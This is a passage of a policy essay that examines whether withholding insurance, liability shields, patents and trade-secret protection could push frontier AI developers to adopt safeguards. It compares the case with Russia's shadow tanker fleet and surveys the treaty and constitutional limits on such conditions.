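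Refusing insurance might affect the people who run a developer more than the company itself. Directors and executives usually rely on the company to reimburse them if shareholders sue them, and on insurance if the company can't. If a disaster bankrupted the company, an executive whose policy excluded AI could therefore lose personal savings. That risk might make executives take safeguards more seriously, even at a company with $131 billion. Berkley's exclusion could have this effect, but it applies to AI in general, so an executive couldn't regain cover by making the company's models safer.

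### Bringing insurers back

CSIS wants insurers to stop excluding AI from their policies. It argues that many American businesses can't do things they can't insure, so widespread exclusions would slow the adoption of AI almost as much as a legal ban. China, by contrast, is taking steps to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to get. CSIS also notes that insurers have often made new technologies safer by telling customers what they had to do to get cover, but most are withdrawing from AI without saying what would bring them back.

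Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that they help keep insurers in the market. Without them, an insurer worried about AI might refuse to cover a business at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects most types of policy to exclude AI in some way, but she thinks some insurers will see an opportunity and cover it for a higher price. It is too early to tell whether the exclusions have slowed AI adoption.

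According to CSIS, AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. They don't know how often losses will occur or how large they could be, and they can't see what AI their customers use or how well they manage it. One faulty model could also injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once, so an insurer can't rely on most of its policyholders having a good year. CSIS makes four recommendations:

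1. The federal standards agency, NIST, should collect reports of AI incidents, as an existing system does for aviation, so that insurers can estimate losses.
2. State and federal officials should work together on AI exclusions before the current wording becomes permanent.
3. Congress should prepare to cover part of the largest losses, along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act.
4. Governments should license independent organisations to check how companies manage AI risks, and should speed up work on standards for those checks.

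The fourth recommendation would help most with safeguards, because an insurer that trusted the checks could charge less for a safer model. The third could do harm, because public money would encourage insurers to return but also give them less reason to be careful. Trout notes that the federal terrorism insurance programme doesn't charge insurers according to risk, and cites evidence that this has made them less careful. Michigan's flat-rate fund had a similar effect on the owners of fuel tanks.

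Congress could limit that problem by covering only losses from models that had passed an independent check. Insurers would then charge more to cover a business that used an unchecked model, or refuse to cover it. The hardware shop would have a reason to choose a safer chatbot, and the developer of an unsafe one would lose customers. Losing 1% of its sales would cost Anthropic about $670 million a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, more than three times the safeguard's $200 million cost.

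A developer can replace its own insurance with cash, but it can't use cash to avoid this pressure as easily. It could promise to pay its customers' losses, but it would then take on the risk that insurers had refused. However, the approach wouldn't affect models that a developer uses only internally, and it would have little effect on models sold mainly to individuals, who rarely ask what their insurance covers.

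## How firms carry on without the protection

Companies that lose a legal protection often find a private substitute, such as secrecy in place of a patent, cash in place of insurance or reputation in place of a court. They can also move the business somewhere the restriction doesn't apply. Russia's oil exporters did this on a large scale after December 2022, when the G7 countries and the EU began denying insurance and other shipping services to Russian oil sold above a set price.

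### Why governments chose insurance

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments wanted to reduce Russia's oil income without taking its oil off the world market, which would have raised prices everywhere. They set a price cap, initially $60 a barrel for crude. Shipping and insurance companies are allowed to serve a cargo only if it sells at or below the cap (The Moscow Times, 2025).

The protection in this case was Western insurance, which was available only for oil sold at a low price. The G7 couldn't stop Russia from selling oil to India or China at whatever price they agreed on, but it had power over the insurers.

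Tanker owners need insurance more than most businesses do. Under the Civil Liability Convention, a treaty revised in 1992, a tanker's owner must pay for oil spills up to a limit. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a government certificate showing that it is insured for this. Countries in the treaty must check that tankers using their ports have insurance, even tankers from countries outside the treaty.

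Twelve mutuals, called protection and indemnity clubs, provide this insurance for about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share the largest claims among themselves. Most have their headquarters in Europe, and they all buy reinsurance from London and other Western markets. A few governments could therefore put pressure on the owners of most of the world's tankers through these clubs.

The clubs knew a lot about ships but not what a buyer in India had paid for the oil on board, so they relied on written assurances from their customers. *EU's New Russia Sanctions Aim for More Effective Oil Price Cap* (Insurance Journal, 2025) notes that the rules left it unclear who had to police the cap.

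### The shadow fleet

Suppose Russian crude sells for $70 a barrel and a tanker holds 700,000 barrels. A seller who obeys a cap of $44.10 gives up $25.90 a barrel, or about $18 million a voyage. If an old tanker costs $40 million, a seller who buys one and ignores the cap earns back its cost in three voyages. If buyers demand a discount of $10 a barrel for handling the oil, doing so takes four voyages.

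At the original cap of $60, the same seller would have given up only $7 million a voyage. A stricter condition therefore gave sellers more reason to do without Western insurance. A more demanding AI safeguard would likewise cost developers more and make giving up the protection more attractive.

Companies with obscure owners bought hundreds of old tankers, many of them from Western shipowners. Often a ship was its company's only asset. Analysts call these tankers the shadow fleet. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from a research group in Kyiv, counted 184 of them among the 285 tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026. Those 184 carried about two-thirds of the oil that Russia exported by sea, or 3.6 million of 5.4 million barrels a day.

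*October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 63% for the same month. The other 37% travelled on tankers owned or insured by companies in the G7 and allied countries, so the cap still applied directly to more than a third of the trade almost four years after it began.

A ship has to register with a country, fly its flag and follow its safety rules. Shadow tankers change flags often. According to KSE Institute, 41 tankers carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea between December 2025 and October 2026. Twenty had come from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 have since changed flags again, mostly to Russia's. Other tankers fly the flag of a country that never registered them.

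Wickenden found that false flags have become less common as more ships openly fly the Russian one.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow tankers under false flags at the end of the month | 112 | 40 |
| Shadow tankers delivering oil under the Russian flag | 20 | 62 |
| Russian-flagged tankers' share of the oil the shadow fleet delivered | 6% | 47% |

A ship under a false flag legally has no nationality, so any country's navy may board it at sea. Boarding a ship that flies the Russian flag means confronting Russia, and this difference probably explains part of the change. When European governments made hiding riskier, the owners turned openly to Russia for protection.

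The owners replaced their insurance in much the same way. In October, 78 of the 184 shadow tankers had Russian insurance, and a state-owned reinsurer backed the Russian market. India, one of the main buyers of the oil, has accepted certificates from several Russian insurers, which satisfies the treaty. Other certificates were worthless. Journalists in Norway and Denmark reported in 2025 that a company called Ro Marine had supplied insurance papers to shadow tankers, although Norway's financial regulator had never licensed it.

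### Money and safety

The cap cost Russia money at first. In January 2023 its main type of crude sold for more than $30 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark, compared with a dollar or two before the war. But much of that discount arose because the EU had stopped buying most Russian seaborne crude on the day the cap began, so exporters had to find distant new customers. The discount shrank during 2023 as the shadow fleet grew. Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025) called the $60 cap "largely ineffective".

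The EU then lowered its cap to $47.60 and later to $44.10. Agence Europe cites an unnamed European source who considers the cap highly effective and points to a 30% drop in Russia's revenue in 2025 and a further 10% in early 2026. But world oil prices also fell in 2025, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies that October, so the drop in revenue can't all be attributed to the cap.

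Later figures are also hard to interpret. Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in October 2026, the most since December 2022, according to Wickenden. But the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers export their oil, had raised prices, and Russia would have gained from that under almost any cap it could evade.

Wickenden also calculates that a fully enforced $30 cap would have cut Russia's revenue from seaborne oil by 25%, or €3.4 billion, in October. If the cap had affected only the 37% of oil on tankers with G7 or allied owners or insurers, the cut would have been about 9%, assuming those tankers carried a similar mix of oil at similar prices to the others. Some of that oil would then have moved to the shadow fleet, reducing the effect further.

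The trade also became more dangerous. KSE Institute found that 93% of the shadow tankers it counted were more than 15 years old. On the Baltic route, which passes through shallow and crowded waters, 68 of 140 tankers belonged to the shadow fleet. The Western clubs inspect ships and can refuse bad ones, so a tanker that leaves them loses its cover and escapes their inspections. Nobody knows whether a Russian insurer would pay for the cleanup if such a tanker ran aground off Denmark, or whether it could get the money past the sanctions.

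The explosion of the tanker *Pablo* off Malaysia in May 2023 gave an idea of what could happen. Three of its crew were never found. The 26-year-old ship, which had previously carried Iranian oil, was almost empty, so there was no large spill. But it had no known insurer, its registered owner had no other ships, and the wreck stayed where it was for months.

The G7 could accept some extra risk of spills because it was trying to reduce Russia's income, not to make shipping safer. A legislature that withholds protection from AI developers would be trying to improve safety. If careless developers responded by leaving the system of audits and insurance, as the tankers did, the law would have failed even if it had cost them a lot of money.

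### The rules in late 2026

The EU's price cap on Russian crude remains at $44.10 a barrel. The EU normally sets it at 15% below the average market price, which would have raised it after the strait closed, but in July 2026 member states froze it for a year. *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (Rudnik and Wiśniewska, 2026) lists insurance, transport and maintenance among the services that EU companies may provide for crude sold at or below the cap.

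The United States, by contrast, never backed the lower cap, and Rudnik and Wiśniewska report that it has suspended its penalties on foreign companies that break American sanctions on Russia. The EU wants to replace the cap with a complete ban on services for tankers carrying Russian oil, but Euronews (2026) reported in April that the ban was on hold until the G7 agreed to it.

Meanwhile, the EU has been blacklisting individual ships, which may not enter its ports or receive services from its companies, whatever price their oil sells for. The list had 673 ships in July, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), and over 690 by mid-November, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). Baltic Exchange's *EU adopts 20th sanctions package against Russia* reports that the EU removed 11 vessels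 in April because they had gone back to complying with the G7's rules. The owners of these few ships evidently thought Western services were worth having again.

The EU has also tried to cut off the supply of ships. Since April, European owners who sell a tanker have had to investigate the buyer and put a "no Russia" clause in the contract (European Commission, 2026), but the fleet already existed by then.

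In November the Commission proposed banning tankers with Russian insurance. FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) explains that all 27 member states would have to agree and that the Commission hadn't defined "insured in Russia". S&P Global, which analyses energy markets, found no such tankers among those unloading in the Netherlands that month and expected little immediate effect. Most of these ships have no reason to visit an EU port, so closing the ports to them would take little away from them. They do need to pass through European waters, and Euronews' *France and UK rally allies in Paris to combat Russia's shadow fleet* (2026) reports that the two countries gathered their allies in early December to discuss the fleet.

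### Small companies with little to lose

Putting each tanker in its own company limits what victims can collect. Any business with a dangerous activity can do the same.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tried to measure how often American companies did this. They studied harms that take years to appear, such as cancer in workers who handle toxic substances. A small company can pay its profits out to its owners long before anyone falls ill, so it may have nothing left by the time workers sue.

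Ringleb and Wiggins couldn't observe why anyone had set up a company, so they compared industries. If owners were trying to avoid liability, the number of small companies should have grown fastest where workers faced the greatest long-term hazards. Between 1967 and 1980, when American courts made it much easier to sue over harm from such hazards, small companies did multiply faster in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by about 20%.

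That is a very large effect to infer from a pattern across industries. Hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, some of which could also have favoured small companies. For instance, regulators began enforcing new environmental and workplace rules in the 1970s and often went easier on small firms. Large manufacturers were also contracting out more work for ordinary commercial reasons. Comparing industries rules out causes that affected the whole economy equally, but not causes that were stronger where the work was dangerous.

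Later critics doubted that big companies try hard to escape lawsuits. In 1996 the law professor Lynn LoPucki predicted that businesses would increasingly arrange their finances so that victims could collect nothing, partly by pledging their assets to lenders. James White replied in 1998, in *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, that the accounts of large public companies showed no such trend. White's evidence concerns secured loans rather than new subsidiaries, so it doesn't refute Ringleb and Wiggins, but it suggests that many companies with a lot to lose don't take every chance to protect it. Akey and Appel's study of toxic emissions is stronger evidence that a company's structure affects how careful it is.

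### A separate company for the risky model

The developer with $131 billion in the earlier example had an expected liability of $1.31 billion a year. If it moves the model to a subsidiary with $2 billion, and the courts respect the separation, its expected liability falls to $20 million. A legislature offering a liability shield in return for safeguards would then lose more than 98% of its leverage.

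A subsidiary with $2 billion couldn't rent enough computing power on its own credit to stay at the frontier. Suppliers would ask the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's debts to them, and the parent would probably agree. That guarantee wouldn't help victims, who can't negotiate their own because they don't know in advance that they will be victims.

The obvious way to block this is to make the parent company liable. Courts can already ignore the separation between companies when owners abuse it, but they don't do so reliably. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases, Robert Thompson found that courts did so in about 40%, and less often for injuries than for broken contracts. Victims would be more likely to succeed by showing that the parent itself was careless. If its engineers trained the model and its executives approved the release, the parent helped cause the harm and can't use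 the subsidiary as a defence. To avoid that liability, a developer would have to move its best engineers into the subsidiary and let them work independently, which few would want to do.

A statute could remove the doubt by treating a group of companies as one developer. California's 2025 law on frontier models similarly adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates to decide which duties apply. A rule like that would work well against Google or Anthropic, whose money is easy to find.

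A rule about parent companies would do much less about companies that really are independent, because they have no parent. A large firm could let a startup with few assets train the risky model and then buy access to it as a customer. Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate covers new small companies as well as subsidiaries. Compulsory insurance would apply to the startup too, because it would need cover before it began.

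### Moving abroad

Whether a developer could escape the safeguard condition by relocating depends on which protection it wants. Moving the head office would achieve almost nothing for patents or liability shields if the condition applies to everyone who seeks them. A company in Singapore that sells to Americans needs a US patent as much as a company in San Francisco does. It would also still want the American liability shield, because American courts will usually hear claims from people injured in the United States by a foreign company's product.

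Moving abroad would help a developer more with protections that attach to the company or its contracts. The developer could reorganise under another country's bankruptcy law, choose English law for its computing contracts, or buy insurance in Bermuda.

Governments can respond by requiring developers to have the safeguards before they can sell their models. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A condition on sales should work well against a developer with paying business customers, since it can't easily hide from them or do without them, but it would work badly against one that uses its best model only internally or offers it free to anyone online.

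Data centres also make it hard for developers to relocate. A company can change its legal address in a few weeks, but a large data centre takes years to build and needs as much electricity as a city. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so it would have to keep paying for its existing data centres even if it left. A new developer has no such commitments and could choose its country at the start, so relocation is a more believable risk with future companies than with the existing ones that lobby about it.

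### A government that supplies the missing protection

Russia's tankers now get much of their insurance and registration from Russia itself, instead of from Western insurance clubs and foreign registers. A government that wanted a frontier developer badly enough could likewise insure it, promise to cover its legal losses, or lend it computing power.

A government that refuses a developer legal protection could still agree to cover its losses. Under a 1958 American law, Public Law 85-804, the Pentagon and some other agencies can promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. If Congress denied a liability shield to developers without safeguards, the Pentagon could still give one of them such a promise to get its model. Congress could prevent this by requiring safeguards for these promises too, but defence officials would ask for an exemption and would probably get one.

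A foreign government is harder to stop. Restrictions on market access and chip sales can both put pressure on a developer with foreign state backing, which may still want American and European customers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Such controls can slow a state-backed developer and raise its costs, but smugglers get some chips through, Washington has repeatedly changed the rules, and China is developing its own chips. The controls also depend on agreement among allies, which can disappear quickly, as the split between Washington and Brussels over Russian oil shows.

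State backing works best for products that buyers badly want and can get more cheaply by ignoring the rules. Russian oil is one such product, and a powerful, low-priced AI model might be another. But oil is much the same whoever ships it, while a bank or hospital that sends confidential data to an AI model cares who runs it. Some customers would therefore avoid a developer that only a foreign government would insure, which makes conditions on market access stronger for AI than for oil.

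### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model weights gives up much of the protection the law could withhold. The weights are no longer a trade secret, and the developer can't charge much for access when anyone can run the model. Losing patents or property rights would therefore hardly affect it.

Few leading developers would publish their weights to avoid the $200 million safeguard. Anthropic makes most of its money by selling access to models that nobody else has, and it wouldn't risk that income. Publishing suits companies that make their money from something else, such as advertising or cloud computing, and newcomers that want attention more than revenue. It also suits a government that wants its country's models used everywhere. Threatening to withhold protection has the least effect on these developers.

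Protection from liability is the main exception. Someone injured by the model could still sue the company that published it, so a rich company would value this protection and might add safeguards to get it. But the claim would be hard to prove if someone else had modified the model first, and a small laboratory would have little money to pay damages.

A legislature would do better to act before training, when the developer still needs a data centre. After release, websites could remove the model's weights, but people would go on sharing copies privately. Requiring safeguards as a condition of computing contracts might work well for the largest models, because few suppliers can provide enough chips. The requirement would become less effective as chips and training methods improved and a given level of ability needed less computing power.

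### What is harder to hide

A frontier developer has fewer ways to hide than an oil tanker, which can switch off its tracking signal, paint on a new name and transfer its oil to another ship at night. Satellites can photograph the developer's data centres, electricity companies know how much power they use, and investors and customers need to know who the developer is. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas there are thousands of tankers and any buyer with $40 million can get one.

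Finding a developer that lacks protection does not necessarily make it easier to stop. Russia's shadow fleet of oil tankers, for example, is not very well hidden. KSE Institute publishes monthly figures on its flags, managers and insurers, and 70 of the 78 tankers with Russian insurance in October were already under sanctions. They kept sailing because Russia backed them, buyers wanted the oil, and few governments were willing to seize them.

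A finished model is much easier to hide than a tanker, because its weights fit on a few hard drives. A government that relies on data centres being easy to spot therefore has to act while the developer is still training the model.

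## Legal limits and the problem of checking safeguards

Treaties and constitutions limit which protections a legislature can withhold and whether it can withhold them from existing models. The main treaty is TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights. It covers patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets, and binds nearly all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States, China and the EU countries.

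### Patents under the TRIPS treaty

Article 27 of the WTO's *TRIPS Agreement* requires countries to offer patents "in all fields of technology" for inventions that are new, inventive and capable of industrial use. Countries may not discriminate between fields. A law that refused patents to AI developers without safeguards would add a fourth requirement and apply it to only one field.

A government could probably defend singling out AI. In 2000 a WTO panel upheld part of a Canadian law on drug patents and accepted that countries may respond in good faith to problems that arise only with certain products. But that case concerned limits on what a patent owner could stop others from doing, so it gives less support to a new condition for getting a patent.

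Article 27 also lets a country refuse a patent if it needs to prevent commercial use of the invention to protect public order or morality, including human life and health. Withholding protections deliberately leaves a developer free to sell its model, so the government will struggle to argue that it must prevent the sale. A ban would fit the exception better, but it isn't enough by itself, because the country must have a reason beyond its own prohibition. Lawyers disagree about whether a country must actually forbid the use or only show that forbidding it would be justified, and no WTO panel has decided. No government has challenged Europe's embryo exclusion at the WTO, although several member states permit the research.

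The exception also depends on the invention, not on who made it, so it wouldn't cover a careless developer's new way to cool a data centre. In *Moral Compass Pointing South*, Evans borrows from Europe and Japan to propose that American patent examiners weigh an invention's moral implications against its benefits. A careless developer's harmless invention would pass that test too.

A requirement to file documents is the weakest kind of condition and the one the treaty is most likely to allow. Article 62 lets countries make patents and trademarks conditional on "reasonable procedures and formalities". A patent office could perhaps demand a safety report with each application, but rejecting applicants for poor safeguards would hardly count as a formality.

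Suspending a developer's right to sue for patent infringement until it restores a safeguard would not conflict with the TRIPS rules on granting patents, but it would conflict with the rules on enforcing them. Those rules require that courts have the power to order infringers to stop and to pay damages. The American rule that protects surgeons from paying damages to patent owners is easier to defend, because Article 27 of TRIPS lets countries exclude surgical methods from patents.

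### Trade secrets, copyright and trademarks

Article 39 requires countries to let a company stop others from dishonestly acquiring or using its information if the information is secret, its secrecy makes it valuable, and the company has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A stricter security standard for frontier model weights fits the last requirement fairly well, but a condition about testing models for dangerous abilities doesn't fit anywhere in the article.

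The article also covers buyers who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that somebody had obtained the information dishonestly. A country that let companies run services on stolen weights would breach the treaty unless the developer had neglected its security.

The treaty treats computer programs as literary works and incorporates the older Berne Convention, which forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities. This rule matters little for weights, because copyright may not cover them.

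Trademark offices have more freedom. A country might be able to refuse to register a chatbot's name because of the developer's conduct, since TRIPS allows grounds for refusal that are consistent with an earlier trademark treaty. But it couldn't refuse on the grounds that chatbots are dangerous, because the nature of the goods can't be a reason for refusal.

### How far the treaty binds

Under the security exception in Article 73 of the WTO text, a country may do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in matters of nuclear material, military supplies, or war and other international emergencies. The American exclusion of atomic weapons from patents easily fits this exception, but a general AI safety law passed in peacetime probably doesn't.

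In 2020 a WTO panel applied the security exception to Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar and in effect closed its courts to the Qatari broadcaster beIN. Saudi rules prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue a pirate service. The panel accepted the security defence for those rules but rejected it for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, because that failure had no plausible connection with cutting ties. A government that invoked an emergency against an AI developer would likewise need to link the emergency to the protection it refused.

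TRIPS only requires countries to protect the intellectual property of each other's nationals. The United States could therefore refuse patents to Anthropic or OpenAI without breaching the treaty, but not to the French developer Mistral. A safety law limited in this way would favour foreign companies, which few legislators would want.

A determined government could also ignore the treaty for a long time. Only governments can bring complaints to the WTO, and its appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing. The United States lost a copyright case in 2000 over music played in bars and shops, and had still not changed its law two decades later. Retaliation is a more serious deterrent, because trading partners could refuse protection to American companies.

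### When withholding takes property

A developer can't bring a WTO complaint, but it can sue under the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that the data was Monsanto's property to the extent that Missouri law treated it as a trade secret. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch.

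| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could the EPA's use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No secrecy for safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | A limited period of exclusive use for some data, with public disclosure of much of it | No |

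Monsanto objected that the 1978 law made it surrender property in return for permission to sell pesticides. The justices answered that the company knew the terms when it applied, and that the terms served a legitimate purpose. Even for the middle period, they refused to stop the EPA from using the data, so Monsanto could only claim compensation afterwards.

A safeguard condition would resemble the 1978 law if it covered only models whose training began after it took effect. Applying it to existing weights would look more like breaking a promise, because federal and state statutes now assure developers that they can sue thieves. The government could then owe compensation approaching the market value of a frontier model. A cautious legislature would therefore exempt existing models and have no influence over those already in use.

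Even for new models, the comparison with Monsanto is imperfect because Monsanto received a registration in exchange for its data, while a developer that lost trade secret protection would receive nothing. The EPA had also argued that Congress could override state property rights in the data. The justices rejected that argument because it would have left the constitutional protection with no force.

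The Court later narrowed the Monsanto ruling. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that it could make raisin growers give up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The justices disagreed because ordinary selling isn't a special government benefit. They said Monsanto's case involved dangerous pesticides, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack". Frontier AI seems closer to pesticides, but the government would still have to show that the safeguard addressed the danger. A public health purpose isn't always enough. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand.

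A new liability shield avoids most of this trouble, because a developer that never qualified for it loses no property.

### Disputes over AI developers' secrets

Courts are now deciding how much secrecy AI developers can expect. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It covers models released since January 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

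Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that such a summary would reveal a real secret. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. But Hattingh thinks the law is weaker where it applies retroactively, back to 2022, because companies cannot now choose to have stayed out of the California market in those years.

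In March a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's training data disclosure law while the company's case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The company's appeal is one of several steps still ahead, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains.

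A drug-pricing case could settle whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever have protected expectations of secrecy. An Oregon law requires drug companies to report how they set prices and lets the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that the law was a taking on its face. The industry asked the Supreme Court to decide the secrecy question, and xAI filed a brief in the case (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked for the federal government's opinion (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026).

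Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had already questioned that reasoning in her partial dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's Monsanto decision. She pointed out that if heavy regulation ruled out any expectation of secrecy, Monsanto should have had none after 1972 either. Her objection matters less for AI because little regulation existed when the first frontier models appeared. Hattingh argues that legislatures should act while developers' expectations are still forming, since trade secret claims become stronger once companies have relied on settled rules.

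### Conditions that involve speech

The First Amendment limits the government's reasons for refusing a benefit, even one it had no duty to offer. The US trademark office refused to register the name of the Slants, an Asian American rock band, because a statute banned the registration of disparaging trademarks. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, it struck down a similar ban on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks, which the office had applied to the clothing brand FUCT. Both bans favoured some viewpoints over others. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Court upheld a rule against registering a living person's name without consent, because the rule applied regardless of the opinion the trademark expressed.

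A condition that developers secure their weights or that models refuse to help design pathogens should pass this test. A condition that a model must not give "hateful" or "biased" answers is much more likely to fail, since officials would have to decide which opinions qualify. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s encryption case in which judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. That decision doesn't bind other courts, so the question remains open.

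Conditions that require a developer to publish information raise a separate problem because they compel speech. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's requirement to report on drug prices, treating the reports as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than most other speech. The court contrasted those reports with a California law that made social media companies say what they considered hate speech, extremism or disinformation. A model card listing tests and known failures resembles the Oregon reports, while a required explanation of how a model treats political misinformation is closer to what the California law demanded.

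A safety case, in which the developer argues that its model is safe enough, falls somewhere between the two. One judge dissented in the Oregon case because the companies had to give reasons for their prices, and a developer could object to explaining its safety decisions on similar grounds. The majority answered that a company can list the factors it considered without expressing an opinion. It also noted that courts usually consider it less of a burden for a company to report to the state, which then publishes the report, than to address the public itself. An AI law could likewise require developers to report to the state and have the state publish the reports.

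### A fair hearing

The government must generally offer fair procedures before it takes away something a company is legally entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to licensing AI models, but they advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer that meets the criteria for certification can claim the certificate as a right if the statute requires officials to grant it ("shall"), but has a weaker claim if the statute only allows them to ("may").

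Judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Because billions of dollars are at stake and the tests are imperfect, a frontier developer could reasonably demand to see the evidence and answer it before an impartial official. TRIPS separately requires that the owner of a revoked patent be able to challenge the revocation in court. If the hearing and appeals lasted two years, the developer might have replaced the model before losing the case. A statute could suspend the protection immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, but judges would expect evidence of urgent danger.

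### What states can withhold

American states control some of the most useful protections, but have no say over others.

| Protection | Who can withhold it | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, copyright and bankruptcy | Congress | States can't undercut the federal system |
| Trade secrets and trademarks | Congress and the states, each under its own law | A developer that loses state protection can still use federal law |
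| Contract enforcement | Mainly the states | The Constitution limits state interference with existing contracts |
| Liability shields | The states for their own law, Congress for the whole country | A federal shield can override state lawsuits |
| Insurance | Mainly the states | Developers can seek cover elsewhere |

A state can't avoid these limits by punishing companies for using a federal right. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down a District of Columbia law against excessive prices for patented drugs because the law reduced the reward Congress had chosen to give inventors. A state would invite the same challenge if it penalised AI developers for enforcing their patents while they lacked safeguards.

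California could cap damages for developers with good safeguards, but only for claims under its own law. It could also stop its courts from enforcing new computing contracts without a safety certificate, though the parties would probably choose another state's law. Congress could prevent people from avoiding either rule by relying on another state's law. It could also override state protection for trade secrets, but it might have to pay compensation.

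### Checking that a safeguard exists

If the law allows protections to be conditional on safeguards, someone has to decide whether a developer meets that condition. The four main methods for deciding this differ in cost and in how they fail.

| Method | Cost | Likely error | How a developer could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | Low | Approves nearly everyone who publishes | Promise little and describe it at length |
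| Outside audit | Moderate, but repeated | Misses whatever the auditor can't see | Choose a lenient auditor or restrict its access |
| Government certificate | High, with scarce technical staff | Delays safe models or relies on outdated tests | Lobby officials or offer them jobs |
| Court finding after harm | Very high, but only when there is a case | Judges a decision with hindsight, years later | Settle, or avoid keeping records |

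The earlier rule for when a developer adopts a safeguard assumed that the checker never refuses a developer that has one. Let e be the chance of such a mistake. Adding the safeguard then reduces the chance of refusal from q to e, and a developer that cares only about money adopts it when

c < (q − e) × (V1 − V0)

With a $200 million safeguard and a legal shield worth $500 million a year, q, the chance that the checker refuses an unsafe developer, must exceed 0.4 if the checker never refuses a safe one. If e, the chance that it wrongly refuses a safe developer, is 0.2, q must exceed 0.6. A checker that refuses safe and unsafe developers equally often gives developers no reason to add safeguards, however strict it is. A bill like SB 3444, which requires only published documents, would fail because it is too lenient, with both q and e close to zero for any developer that published them.

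Unlike the other methods, a court can order a developer to hand over internal emails and make its engineers testify under oath. But knowing that the harm occurred can make a reasonable precaution look inadequate to the court. The court also examines only the safeguards that appear to have failed, so a developer whose weak security never led to a theft would keep its protection.

Government inspectors can demand access before release, but they may depend on the company's own experts. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Independent experts are also scarce in frontier AI, where developers can pay them far more than a government can.

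### Paper compliance and lenient certifiers

A checker that mainly reads documents may certify a safeguard that was never put in place. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the implants or the company's business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading a policy on securing model weights without ever trying to steal any.

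Certifiers also have a commercial reason to be lenient if the companies they check choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

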